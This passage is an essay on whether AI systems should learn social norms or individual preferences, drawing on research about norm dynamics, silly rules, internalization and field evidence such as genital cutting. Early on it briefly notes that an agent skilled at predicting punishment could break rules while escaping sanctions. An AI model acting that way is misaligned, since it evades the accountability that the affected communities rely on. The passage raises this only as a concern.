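Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that static documents such as constitutions are not enough. Any list of norms will go out of date, so she wants AI systems to be able to read norms as they change. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call this ability *normative competence*. A system that has it notices sanctions, works out which behavior drew them, and adjusts what it does. It can also predict how the norms will change.

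Their theory of norms starts from punishment, which for them includes mockery and refusing to do business with someone. People avoid what others reliably punish. A community therefore has stable norms when its members are willing to punish and agree on what deserves punishment. A court or legislature may decide this, or people may work it out by talking.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell apply this view to an AI agent that has to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online, a test that the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023. The agent would have to choose products, suppliers and staff, and no set of instructions could cover every way those choices might offend somebody or break a law. Competence at predicting what people punish wouldn't be enough to make the agent trustworthy, since it would also help the agent break rules without being punished. The three researchers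 therefore also want *normative compliance*, meaning that the agent keeps following a community's rules as they change.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues want systems to know what norms mean and what justifies them. In some places people bow to show respect, and audiences applaud to show appreciation. A learner that represents only preferences has to assume that people like bowing or benefit from it. It could not infer from either assumption that a handshake serves the same purpose elsewhere.

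This is very different from following rules without asking why they exist. Supporters of the view therefore disagree about how much a system has to understand, and their answers to the main objections depend on how much understanding they think it needs.

### Norms that are unjust or unwanted

Some norms are unjust, and others survive even though most people who follow them dislike them. An assistant that learns from sanctions will advise its user to obey these norms too. That may be good advice for an individual user, because the sanctions are real, but an AI system can also help keep such a norm going. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that AI agents should take part in punishing violations, for example by refusing to deal with a company that flouts the law. Otherwise, people will have less reason to comply as they deal more with machines and less with one another.

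Suppose everyone in an office stays until eight because they think the others approve of it, though each would rather leave at six. If the office's AI agents correctly detect this norm and start to mark down people who leave early, the staff will see this as more evidence of approval, and the norm will be harder to abandon.

One reply comes from Adam Smith, whom the Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes as a model. Smith thought that a moral person tries to avoid *deserving* blame, even when nobody would blame her. She judges this by imagining how a fair and well-informed observer would see her conduct. An AI system that did the same would consider more than how often people reproach a behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system can follow the norms people would agree to under fair conditions, even if those people have never met to discuss them. Under such conditions, the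 office staff would agree to leave at six. On the stricter versions of this idea, a norm must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, so 60 percent of the public can't adopt a norm of exploiting the other 40 percent.

Both replies are reasonable, but they require the system to learn more than the norm. To know that the staff would agree to leave at six, it has to know that they want to go home, which is an underlying preference that nothing they do at work shows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that the system still needs to know much less than everything everyone wants. It has to find out whether anyone has a serious complaint about one rule, and it could ask them. In the abstract for the ICML talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield also proposes juries to give people democratic oversight of how models behave. These juries could hear complaints about norms that few people would dare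 to break.

### Holding norms in place

Even a good norm can outlast the circumstances that made it useful. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this risk for a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. In the model, *V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's record of them, and *E* for the values that would serve the user best under current conditions. In its simplest form,

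$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V) \qquad\qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

The dots denote rates of change. The user learns from experience, which moves *V* toward *E* at rate *w*. The assistant bases its advice on its record of the user's past values, so the advice pulls the user toward *M* with strength α. The record moves toward the user's current values at rate λ.

If conditions change steadily, the user ends up lagging behind them by a fixed time of (1 + α/λ)/*w*. With the default settings (*w* = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1), this is 40 time steps, compared with 20 for a user whom the assistant doesn't influence. The assistant's record stays 10 steps behind the user, however strongly the assistant pulls. Users in the model rely on an assistant as long as its record resembles them, so a stronger pull gives them no reason to rely on it less. In a simulation of one sudden, large change,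 users soon recovered when the pull was weak (α = 0.1), but when it was strong (α = 0.5), they stayed mismatched to the new conditions and kept using their assistants.

These assistants learn personal values, but the same equations can describe an AI that follows norms. Let *V* be the average of what people in a community currently think and do, and *M* the AI's record of it. An AI that learned norms by copying current practice would then double the delay in the same way. If the AI could instead track the conditions themselves, so that *M* followed *E* at the same rate, the delay would be a weighted average of the AI's 10 steps and the people's own 20, or about 13. People would then adapt faster than they would by themselves. Norm-following AI can therefore avoid holding norms in place, but only if it has learned what the norms are supposed to achieve.

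The delay can also spread to institutions. Tomašev and colleagues model this by having *E* partly follow people's values, as laws follow public opinion. If institutions close 5 percent of the gap between *E* and those values at each step, then without AI influence, conditions change at half the pace that outside forces alone would produce. With the default assistant, they change at a third of that pace. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

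Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that weakens its pull and updates its record faster when its user falls behind. A real system would have to detect that lag from indirect signs. Their model also assumes that *E* always moves in the right direction. If conditions came to reward contempt for human rights, an AI that held people to their older values might protect them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish this protection from harmful delay.

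Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell rely on institutions to manage changes in norms. When a legislature makes seat belts compulsory, an AI system that reads the current law can follow the new rule the same day. But no legislature decides how people greet each other. Such customs change when a few people start doing something different and put up with odd looks. If everyone's assistant recommends the usual greeting, fewer people may try a new one.

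### What to do with a convention

An AI system acting for someone should usually follow the conventions of the people around that person, and switch if the person moves somewhere with different ones. It shouldn't defend a pure convention against people who want to change it, because they would lose nothing lasting if they all changed together. If another convention would suit everyone better, the system can point this out and let them decide.

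Knowing a group's norm is not enough to judge whether another would be better. Edelman and colleagues suggest that one norm may be better than another if it lets a group reliably reach better equilibria. An assistant that knew only the custom of Lewis's two friends, and not how much each of them likes each place, couldn't tell that they have a better equilibrium available.

A system that serves several communities also has to keep their conventions separate. Tomašev and colleagues describe two groups whose best values lie at +1 and −1. If social influence is strong enough, both groups end up near 0. That might be a tolerable compromise for some values, but averaging the British and American rules about which side of the road to drive on would put drivers in the middle.

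### What the rule is for

The last objection is that people keep meeting situations for which they have no norm. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell accept this as unavoidable. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything, so people fall back on norms and laws, which have gaps of their own. They propose that the system predict how the community would judge the new case. Edelman and colleagues propose that it work out which rule the affected people would agree to. In their example, an AI moderator rigidly enforces a rule against slurs and bans members of a minority who are reclaiming such words, even though the rule presumably exists to protect them.

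Tipping shows how much a system has to know. A hypothetical diner named Dana moves from Chicago, where diners tip about 20 percent, to Tokyo, where they generally don't tip. The table shows what three assistants would recommend. The first has inferred from years of card payments that Dana likes leaving 20 percent. The second just follows the local rule. The third knows that in Chicago a tip helps pay the waiter and expresses thanks.

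| | Preference learner | Literal norm follower | Learner that knows the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary dinner in Tokyo** | Leave 20 percent | Leave nothing | Leave nothing |
| **A Tokyo waiter runs after Dana with her lost passport** | Leave 20 percent | Leave nothing | Thank him warmly and perhaps bring a small gift later |
| **On a visit to Chicago, a restaurant pays its staff from a service charge** | Add 20 percent | Add 20 percent | Add nothing |

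The literal norm follower does as well at an ordinary dinner as the learner that accounts for the purpose of tipping, and ordinary dinners are most of what Dana needs it to handle. A learner that modeled tipping as a game would also stop tipping in Tokyo if its designer had included other people's reactions in the payoffs. The literal norm follower could handle the Chicago service charge if someone added an exception to its rule, while the learner that accounts for the purpose of tipping can handle the first such restaurant it encounters without one.

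But the purpose of the norm may not be Dana's reason for following it. If she tips to thank people, she will want another way to do that in Tokyo. If she tips because she once waited tables and cares what waiters earn, she might like to know which restaurants pay well. If she tips only to avoid a glare from the waiter, she may be glad to stop. For any of these reasons, she would tip 20 percent in Chicago and nothing at an ordinary dinner in Tokyo, so the norm and its purpose aren't enough for an assistant to identify which reason is hers.

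Suppose Dana opens a restaurant in Chicago and asks whether to abolish tips and raise wages. The local norm of tipping doesn't settle this, because she is asking whether to replace it. The answer depends on what her waiters and customers want, including how much they care about tips. A good assistant of the kind Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe would say that it doesn't know and suggest asking them. This is sensible advice for a restaurant with twelve waiters, but it is much harder to follow when millions of people share the custom.

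Their answers could also change after the switch. Waiters who had never worked without tips might come to prefer a steady wage. After ten years in Tokyo, Dana might find tipping distasteful.

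## The view that people come to value their conventions

Internalization is the process by which someone comes to want to follow a norm or convention for its own sake. For example, Dana might at first not tip in Tokyo because others don't, but find tipping distasteful after ten years there. Supporters of the fourth view think internalization happens all the time. People can come to care about a practice that began arbitrarily, so a learner that discards it as mere convention also makes a mistake.

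This view conflicts most directly with the plan of modeling the game, in which a learner treats the payoffs as what people want and the equilibrium as a fact about where they live. Gillian Hadfield said in a 2020 talk that "values are the equilibria of a normative system", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* If she is right, a learner that sets the equilibrium aside may be discarding the values it was meant to learn.

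### The Awá arrows

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes a hypothetical AI system that has to learn to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. The details come from a 2011 ethnography by González-Ruibal, Hernando and Politis.

The system would see Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each arrow is 1.4 to 1.7 meters long, to suit its owner's height. The men sometimes share bamboo for the points but never the arrows, and the Awá bury a man's arrows with him. The men use only dark feathers. They smoke the shaft, point and feathers over a grill, then keep the arrows warm in smoke unless the arrows are bundled in the rafters of a hut.

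Much of this seems to do nothing for hunting. Smoke may make a shaft harder and straighter, but smoking feathers or keeping a finished arrow warm has no obvious use. The men also carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season they took 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A system using IRL might work out which steps make an arrow fly well and drop the others.

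It would then have no reason to avoid bright feathers, for example. One man in the village does use them, on arrows 2.3 meters long, and the others mock him. He is the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village, and the ethnographers describe his arrows as another sign that he is losing his "Awá-ness". The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and only women work with them, making headbands and bracelets that men wear in rituals. The Awá also associate fire and cooking with masculinity and the divine, so smoking an arrow may have a meaning too.

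The mockery is good evidence of a norm, although it concerns only one man, who may have been an outsider before anyone minded his arrows. It is weaker evidence of what the other men want, because a man might smoke his feathers because a cold arrow would feel wrong to him, or only to avoid being laughed at. The fourth view combines three claims that a learner needs to distinguish: that a practice is useful to the group as a signal, that people resent anyone who breaks it, and that it has shaped their own tastes.

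### Silly rules as a signal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule silly if following it gives no one else a direct material benefit, as with most dress codes. Important rules do give others such a benefit, as speed limits do by making accidents less likely. Driving on the right is a convention but not a silly rule, because following it protects other people from collisions. The label is deliberately provocative, and the researchers stress that the rules aren't silly to the people who follow them.

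They explain why groups might benefit from such rules with a model in which members depend on one another to enforce the important ones. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group or leave for good. Leaving pays 0.
2. Chance pairs up those who stay and selects a rule for each pair, either silly or important.
3. Members who are willing to punish violations pay a small cost to signal it.
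4. One member of each pair becomes the potential victim and the other the bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
5. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

Apart from the burden of signaling, staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so each member estimates it from the bystanders she has met. She learns as much about a bystander when the rule is silly as when it is important, and when it is silly she risks nothing by finding out.

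In this model, silly rules add encounters without replacing those that involve important rules. If nine rules in ten are silly, a member meets ten bystanders for every one she would meet under the important rules alone. Suppose that 60 percent of members are punishers, but a shock has left her so unsure of this that her estimate carries the weight of only two past encounters. With no silly rules, there is a 40 percent chance that the next bystander is not a punisher, which would lower her estimate from 60 to 40 percent. With silly rules, she would have ten encounters in the same time, and the chance that her estimate would then be below half is only about 17 percent.

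Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each combination of settings.

| | True share of punishers | Weight of members' past experience | Groups with many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settled group** | 60% | 50 encounters | More likely to shrink and collapse, especially if signals are expensive |
| **Group whose members have lost confidence** | 60% | 2 encounters | More likely to survive if signals are cheap |
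| **Group that has lost its punishers** | 40% | 2 encounters | Collapse sooner if signals are cheap |

In the second case, when nine in ten rules were silly, about 75 percent of groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. The quick collapse in the third case is an advantage, because people were better off leaving.

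Silly rules do harm when each signal takes too much from the sender's payoff. At a loss of 0.02 per signal, settled groups with the most silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the fewest kept their size. With 60 percent punishers, an encounter over an important rule is worth 0.1 to a member on average, or 0.2 in the half of cases where she is the potential victim. If 95 percent of rules are silly, only one encounter in 20 is over an important rule, and a punisher who signals in all 20 loses 0.4. Punishers then have good reason to leave, and the group loses its enforcement when they do.

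In the model, anyone who enforces one rule enforces them all. This was not true in the Athens subway, where a newcomer who used enforcement on the escalators to predict enforcement against littering would have been badly wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that doesn't distinguish silly rules from important ones would make two errors. It would expect both kinds to vary equally from place to place, so it would be too confident that a dress code applies elsewhere and not confident enough that a speed limit does. It would also treat every enforced rule as equally important, so if it couldn't follow them all, it would relax them all equally when it should compromise on the silly ones first.

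That last piece of advice is dangerous where people have internalized a rule. Burying the dead is silly by this definition, because one family's burial gives the neighbors no direct material benefit. A system that compromised on silly rules first would give up burial before it gave up a parking regulation. The usefulness of silly rules as signals doesn't protect burial either, since another rule that is easy to follow could serve as a signal just as well.

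### Practice at punishing

Silly rules might also help a group by giving its members practice. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, using simulated agents that learned everything by trial and error. Each population had 12 agents, and eight of them at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point from every berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it had trouble learning which kind was poisonous.

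An agent could also fire a beam at another agent. The shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. Eating a taboo berry changed the eater's color, which only the other agents could see, and an agent that hit a marked eater gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Köster and colleagues trained five populations with no taboo, 15 with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and 15 with both that taboo and one on a harmless berry.

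The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo. After the initial learning, they also earned more in total with that taboo than without it, even with the losses from punishment included. The pointless second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised earnings further for a while. When training was divided into ten equal periods, populations with two taboos earned significantly more than those with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The second taboo led to more violations early on, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. An agent chases and hits a violator in the same way whichever berry it ate, so practice on the harmless berry also made enforcement of the useful taboo faster and more reliable.

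The advantage was temporary, and Köster and colleagues supplied both the taboos and a generous reward for enforcing them. The experiment therefore shows that a pointless taboo can speed up learning in a group, but not how people came to have such taboos.

In a further test, Köster and colleagues put trained agents alone in an empty room with one berry. Agents from populations with two taboos avoided the harmless taboo berry even there, although nobody could punish them and the berry had always been worth as much as any other. The researchers liken the time an agent takes to approach an object to a revealed preference, and by that measure the agents disliked the berry. But their reward function had never changed. They had kept a habit they learned from punishment, and the test gave them no chance to unlearn it. An IRL system would have inferred from their behavior that they disliked the berry.

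Later experiments tested whether newcomers can learn silly rules. Wynn and colleagues gave their communities of language models 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". Newcomers mostly failed to follow the rules when they had only a record of their last ten debates, but did much better with a separate component for inferring norms. In *NormGym*, Li and colleagues found that only 34 percent of the rules in GPT-5.6 Sol's final descriptions were correct or partly correct. Neither study tested whether silly rules help a group.

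### Resentment

Drivers get angry at someone on the wrong side of the road, and the economist Robert Sugden thinks that feelings like this give conventions their moral force. In *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (2005), he argues that a rule is likely to acquire this force if nearly everyone follows it and each person who follows it benefits when the people she deals with follow it too. His later article *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (2019) describes the psychology behind this. People feel resentment when someone deliberately harms them by doing what they had good reason not to expect, and bystanders who follow the rule sympathize with the person harmed.

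None of this requires anyone to like the rule itself. As on the Athens escalators, anger at a violation is evidence that people rely on a rule, but not that they would mind replacing it.

Moral feelings that grow out of people's interests can still extend beyond those interests. Sugden describes a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection for any of them who fell sick. In his model, each worker had an interest in paying, because anyone who refused lost the right to be helped. Someone permanently unable to pay could offer nothing in return. Yet Sugden thinks people would easily include her, because a rule that every healthy worker must pay is close to a rule that only those able to pay must do so. A learner that treated the collection purely as insurance would miss the concern for others that led people to include her.

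Sugden's account fits the Awá arrows less well. One man's bright feathers do the other hunters no material harm, so the second condition fails unless they already mind the feathers. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler explanation. People tend to like what is familiar and dislike the unexpected, so they are friendlier toward someone who does the familiar thing. If so, long exposure to a practice gives people some liking for it, and their apparent resentment of someone who departs from it may partly be a matter of taste.

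### How a practice becomes a taste

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes how such a taste could form. In this theory, people decide what to do much as a language model continues a text. They act as if they were asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The paper's example is someone who prefers 16th-century Mongolian folk music to electronic dance music. She remembers many happy hours listening to folk music and few listening to electronic music, concludes that she is the kind of person who likes folk music, and puts some on. With repetition, the choice becomes automatic.

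On this view, people's behavior produces their preferences, which is the reverse of what IRL assumes. The paper quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Once formed, a preference can persist even when incentives favor acting against it. Someone whose friends have always encouraged her to eat vegetables may come to think of herself as a vegetarian, and then she won't buy meat just because it is on sale.

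Joel Leibo, who worked on both this theory and the berry experiment, has since developed the theory further with several of the same colleagues. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) contrast it with models like the berry experiment, in which researchers have to specify rewards in advance. They argue that their theory explains the same facts with fewer assumptions. They say that theories with rewards need extra mechanisms to explain changing tastes, not that they can't explain them. Their argument is about which model is simpler, so it leaves open how often conventions change what people want.

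Economists have gathered some evidence on whether people come to value their conventions. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviews how markets and other institutions affect people's values and tastes, and compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent. People can acquire preferences through mere exposure, through the work they do, and through the wish to be consistent. In an experiment on work by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, less than four hours of assigned tasks changed people's attitudes toward matters that nobody had mentioned, including family life. On consistency, the psychologist Leon Festinger expected a factory worker promoted to foreman to adopt the opinions of other foremen quickly, because giving orders would clash with his earlier opinions. Bowles admits that few of the effects he describes have evidence that would convince a confirmed skeptic.

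Bowles also explains how to tell a changed preference from a changed incentive. A waiter may smile at customers only because the manager is watching. If he has internalized the practice, he will also smile in places where nobody pays him to. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* holds that the less a person's compliance depends on outside rewards, the more she follows the norm for its own sake. By this standard, an Awá hunter who smoked his feathers even when he lived alone would have internalized the rule.

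People who share a practice may not have internalized the same thing. *A theory of appropriateness* cites research on a Jain ritual in which worshippers place a flower on an idol. Some said they did it to become pure like the flower, and others because the scent made worship more pleasant. Others said it meant nothing and was simply what Jain worshippers do. An assistant that offered a scentless paper flower might satisfy only some of them.

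### Towns that no longer share their tastes

Comparing two towns with opposite habits separated taste from convention only on the assumption that people in both had the same tastes. Internalization breaks that assumption in a systematic way. Suppose that people come to like the side of the road they grew up with, and like it more the more dominant it was. Their liking for the right is then *b* = *h*(2*q* − 1), where *q* is the share who keep right and *h* measures how strongly people internalize the local practice. Putting this into the driving equation gives

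$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = m(2q-1) + h(2q-1) = (m+h)(2q-1)$$

The equation *m* + *h* = 4.69 holds both in a town where 99 percent of people keep right and in a town where 1 percent do. A learner that assumes shared tastes will infer that *m* = 4.69 and *b* = 0, a pure convention, even if *m* = 0 and everyone in each town strongly prefers the local side. Adding more towns doesn't separate *m* from *h*, because the two appear only as a sum in the equation for every settled town of this kind.

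| Value of matching (*m*) | Strength of internalization (*h*) | Share keeping right in the right-side town | Share keeping right in the left-side town | Share keeping right among newcomers from the right-side town to the left-side one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.69 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 2.345 | 2.345 | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 0 | 4.69 | 99% | 1% | 99% |

Only the newcomers behave differently in the three cases, because they have the tastes of one town and the neighbors of another. After enough years, their tastes may change too.

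The bottom row is more plausible for food or funerals than for driving. If a government forced the first town to change its practice, adults there would lose about 4.5 units on average. Children who grew up after the change would lose nothing, and as adults they would object just as strongly to changing back. A planner therefore can't choose between the two practices by asking which one people prefer, because each generation prefers the one it grew up with. Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, an essay on a later book by Bowles, similarly concludes that economists can't predict a policy's effects while holding preferences fixed, because policies change preferences.

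### When people accept what harms them

If people can come to like almost any practice by following it, then their liking it is weak evidence that it is good for them. The philosopher Jon Elster developed this objection in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach must be sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people unknowingly adjust them to what is available.

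Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), applies the idea to poverty and the position of women. She describes Jayamma, a woman in southern India who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. Men there could move on to easier, better-paid jobs but women couldn't, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. A learner that relied on her behavior and lack of complaints would infer that the arrangement suited her. *A theory of appropriateness* also concedes that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilize bad behavior.

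Defenders of the fourth view can reply that adapting to circumstances is often healthy. Nussbaum agrees, and says children who wish they could fly like birds are probably better off dropping the wish. She asks whether people have certain basic capabilities, including health, bodily safety and education, and she distrusts preferences that lead them to go without these. She doesn't dismiss a preference merely because circumstances formed it. By this standard, we can condemn the kiln's treatment of Jayamma without condemning smoked feathers. However, an AI system that used the standard would need a list of capabilities that it hadn't learned from anyone's behavior, and people disagree about what belongs on such a list.

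Elster suggests looking at whether a preference changes when the options do. If a woman prefers the country while she lives there, the city once she has moved, and the country again when she returns, her preference follows her situation. If she has tried both and still prefers the city after returning to the country, she has probably learned what suits her. By this test, Dana's distaste for tipping would be adaptive if it disappeared after a few weeks back in Chicago. That wouldn't be a reason for her assistant to ignore it while she lives in Tokyo, where it harms nobody.

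Uma Narayan objects to treating women who follow restrictive customs as dupes. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), she discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who complain that veiling is uncomfortable and that seclusion limits their education, but who also value veiling as a mark of propriety. They accept a bundle of practices but want only parts of it. An AI learning from their behavior would be wrong either to record the whole bundle as a preference or to dismiss it all as imposed. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders who suspect a preference is adaptive should examine that suspicion together with the person who has the preference.

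An AI system could reasonably treat an internalized convention as a real preference by default, and examine it more closely when it leaves someone without things that nearly everyone needs. The system would also have to identify who holds the preference. Most Awá hunters may by now want dark feathers for their own sake, but the man with the bright ones evidently doesn't, so a system that recorded the Awá as wanting dark feathers would be wrong about him.

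## Can evidence about people tell a convention from a preference?

Supporters of the four views disagree about whether anyone can separate conventions from preferences in practice. Social scientists have worked on this problem for decades, using evidence that roadside cameras don't collect, such as changes in the law, anonymous surveys and experiments.

### A country that switched sides

At five in the morning on September 3, 1967, Swedes switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum with 53 percent turnout, 83 percent had voted to stay on the left and 15.5 percent to move to the right. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963. Sweden's neighbors drove on the right, and more than 90 percent of Swedish drivers had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking on narrow roads dangerous.

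Swedes changed sides together that morning, and accidents fell at first. If they had kept left purely out of taste, and that taste had been as strong as in the earlier driving example, 99 percent of them would have stayed on the left. Okinawa's American administrators moved traffic to the right in 1945, and Japan moved it back to the left in 1978. People there switched in a day, despite 33 years of driving on the right.

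A switch like this shows that people care more about matching others than about which side they prefer, but they may still have a preference. Suppose a Swede would choose the left 99 percent of the time on an empty road (*b* = −5), and that matching other drivers was worth 20 to her. Once 99 percent of the others kept right, the right would be better for her by 20 × 0.98 − 5 = 14.6, and she would almost never drive on the left. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) mentions a religious party in Pakistan, where traffic keeps left, that decreed that the pious must drive on the right. It withdrew the decree two weeks later, after several serious accidents. Its followers had their own reason to prefer the right, but a camera would soon have recorded them driving on the left like everyone else. A switch reveals more about preferences where failing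 to match others does little harm, as with greetings.

Unlike drivers on the road, voters in the referendum were choosing a side for everyone, which is the choice a planner needs to know about. Still, the 83 percent may have liked the left, feared accidents during the change, or not wanted to pay for it. A second vote ten years after the switch would have helped to separate these motives, because people who mainly disliked upheaval would have voted to stay on the right, while those who still preferred the left would have voted to go back.

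### Farms with similar soil and different contracts

Many Illinois landowners let tenants farm their land in return for a share of the crop. If each landowner and tenant bargained only over what that farm was worth, the split would depend on the soil. Suppose one farm yields 100 bushels an acre and another yields 150, and a tenant would do the same work on either for 50 bushels an acre. The owner of the poorer farm would have to offer half the crop, but the owner of the better farm would need to offer only a third.

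Young and Burke (2001), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, found that contracts were much more uniform than this. In a survey of several thousand farms, more than 98 percent of the share contracts gave the tenant a share of one-half, three-fifths or two-thirds. Equal shares dominated in the north of the state and the other two splits in the south, although many farms in the two regions had similar soil.

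Young and Burke explain this with a model in which landowners and tenants renegotiate from time to time and care about both their expected returns and following local practice. The most likely outcome is a patchwork of areas, with nearly uniform terms within each area and abrupt changes at the boundaries. A companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, also tests the prediction that if custom fixes the tenant's share, tenants on better land should earn more without working harder. In its example, an equal split gives the tenant on the better farm 75 bushels an acre instead of 50. In the Illinois data, tenants' net returns rose sharply with the quality of the land, which strongly confirmed the prediction.

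This is good evidence that the terms aren't simply what suits each farm. Some economists answer that uniform shares may be the best response to incentive problems, because a tenant can skimp on several things and no single split corrects them all. That could explain why contracts vary so little within a region, but it doesn't explain as easily why similar land is rented on different terms in the north and the south.

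But the survey can't show whether farmers have come to prefer their local terms. In the working-paper version, Young and Burke suggest that a customary contract lasts partly because it shapes what people expect to be fair. A northern tenant may ask for half because his neighbors get half, or because any other split now seems wrong to him. As with drivers who come to like the side they grew up with, researchers would learn most from those who move across the boundary.

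### A marriage convention?

Researchers have disagreed most openly over female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. More than 200 million living women and girls have undergone it. It has no known medical benefit and can cause infection, infertility and death in childbirth. Adults make the decision, so the practice can at most reveal what adults want, and an AI that treated it as the whole community's preference would ignore what the girls want.

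Mackie argued in 1996 that parents who have their daughters cut are caught in a bad convention. In his account, they want their daughters to marry well, and parents who refuse alone put their daughter's marriage at risk if other families expect brides to have been cut, though nobody gains from cutting where it isn't expected. Both patterns are stable, and nearly everyone would be better off in the second, so the parents are in the position of Lewis's two friends but with far more at stake. "They do it because they love their daughters," Mackie told UC San Diego, "and they will stop because they love them." If he is right, the parents' underlying preference is for their daughter's security, and cutting is only the local way to get it.

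Mackie's main precedent is footbinding, which lasted about a thousand years in China and ended in a single generation. Reformers founded associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Members' children could therefore marry one another, and no family had to give up the practice alone. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

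We would expect a convention to collapse quickly, but a change in everyone's circumstances can also make a practice collapse quickly. The anthropologist Hill Gates argued that footbinding declined as factory-made goods replaced the textiles that women with bound feet had made at home. Almost none of the people Gates surveyed remembered any campaign against it. Mackie thinks the two explanations are compatible and points to signs that the reformers influenced rural families indirectly.

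Mackie cites a 1980 survey of Somali university students on cutting itself. Of the 70 women, 60 percent thought the practice should be abolished, but 66 percent planned it for their own daughters, so at least 26 percent must have held both positions. Mackie calls this a sure sign of an inferior convention. The survey is the most direct evidence in the article because it compares what people would choose for everyone with what they would choose alone, though the sample was small and unusually educated.

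Mackie predicted that pledges would work in Africa as they had in China. He later reported that villagers in Senegal had come up with the same technique without knowing of his article, and that it was spreading. Development agencies spent millions of dollars a year on programs based on his theory.

### Forty-five communities in Sudan

The theory makes a prediction that researchers can check without asking anyone's motives. Suppose a successful marriage is worth *b* to a family, cutting costs *c*, and a marriage succeeds only if both families follow the same practice. If a share *p* of families cut, a family that cuts can expect *pb* − *c* and a family that doesn't can expect (1 − *p*)*b*. The two are equal when

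$$p = \frac{b+c}{2b}$$

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, the tipping point is 60 percent. If 70 percent of families cut, cutting is worth 5 and not cutting is worth 3, so more families take it up. If 50 percent cut, the values are reversed and families give it up. Cutting rates should therefore end up near zero or near 100 percent, with few communities in between.

In "Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm" (*Science*, 2015), Efferson, Vogt and colleagues looked for this gap in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents might not have answered honestly, so the researchers relied on a local custom. Families put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time in her early childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. The team photographed the feet of nearly all girls starting primary school, about 2,300 in total. Doctors giving the usual school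 medical exam also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for cut.

One community had a rate of 100 percent. The other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap. The researchers compared two models. In the first, there are two types of community, one that cuts and one that doesn't. In the second, every community has its own rate. The second model was better supported, by more than 80 billion to one, even after a penalty for using 44 parameters instead of three.

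A single village might contain two separate marriage markets, one where families practice cutting and one where they don't, and its average cutting rate would then lie in the middle. Efferson and colleagues checked this in two ways. They asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and every community had some people who would refuse and some who wouldn't. In an extended model that allowed for this variation and for separate marriage markets, a stable mix of practices still could not arise. They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how readily someone links a picture with good or bad words. If there were two opposed norms, people's scores should have formed two clusters, but they formed only one.

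Efferson and colleagues concluded that families were not collectively stuck in a coordination game, though they stressed that coordination could still matter to some of them. Many parents might value cutting for, say, religious reasons and continue regardless of what their neighbors did, in which case a pledge would do little. Vogt warned in a University of Zurich news release that a public declaration might only bring together families who were already inclined to stop.

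### Conformists who behave differently

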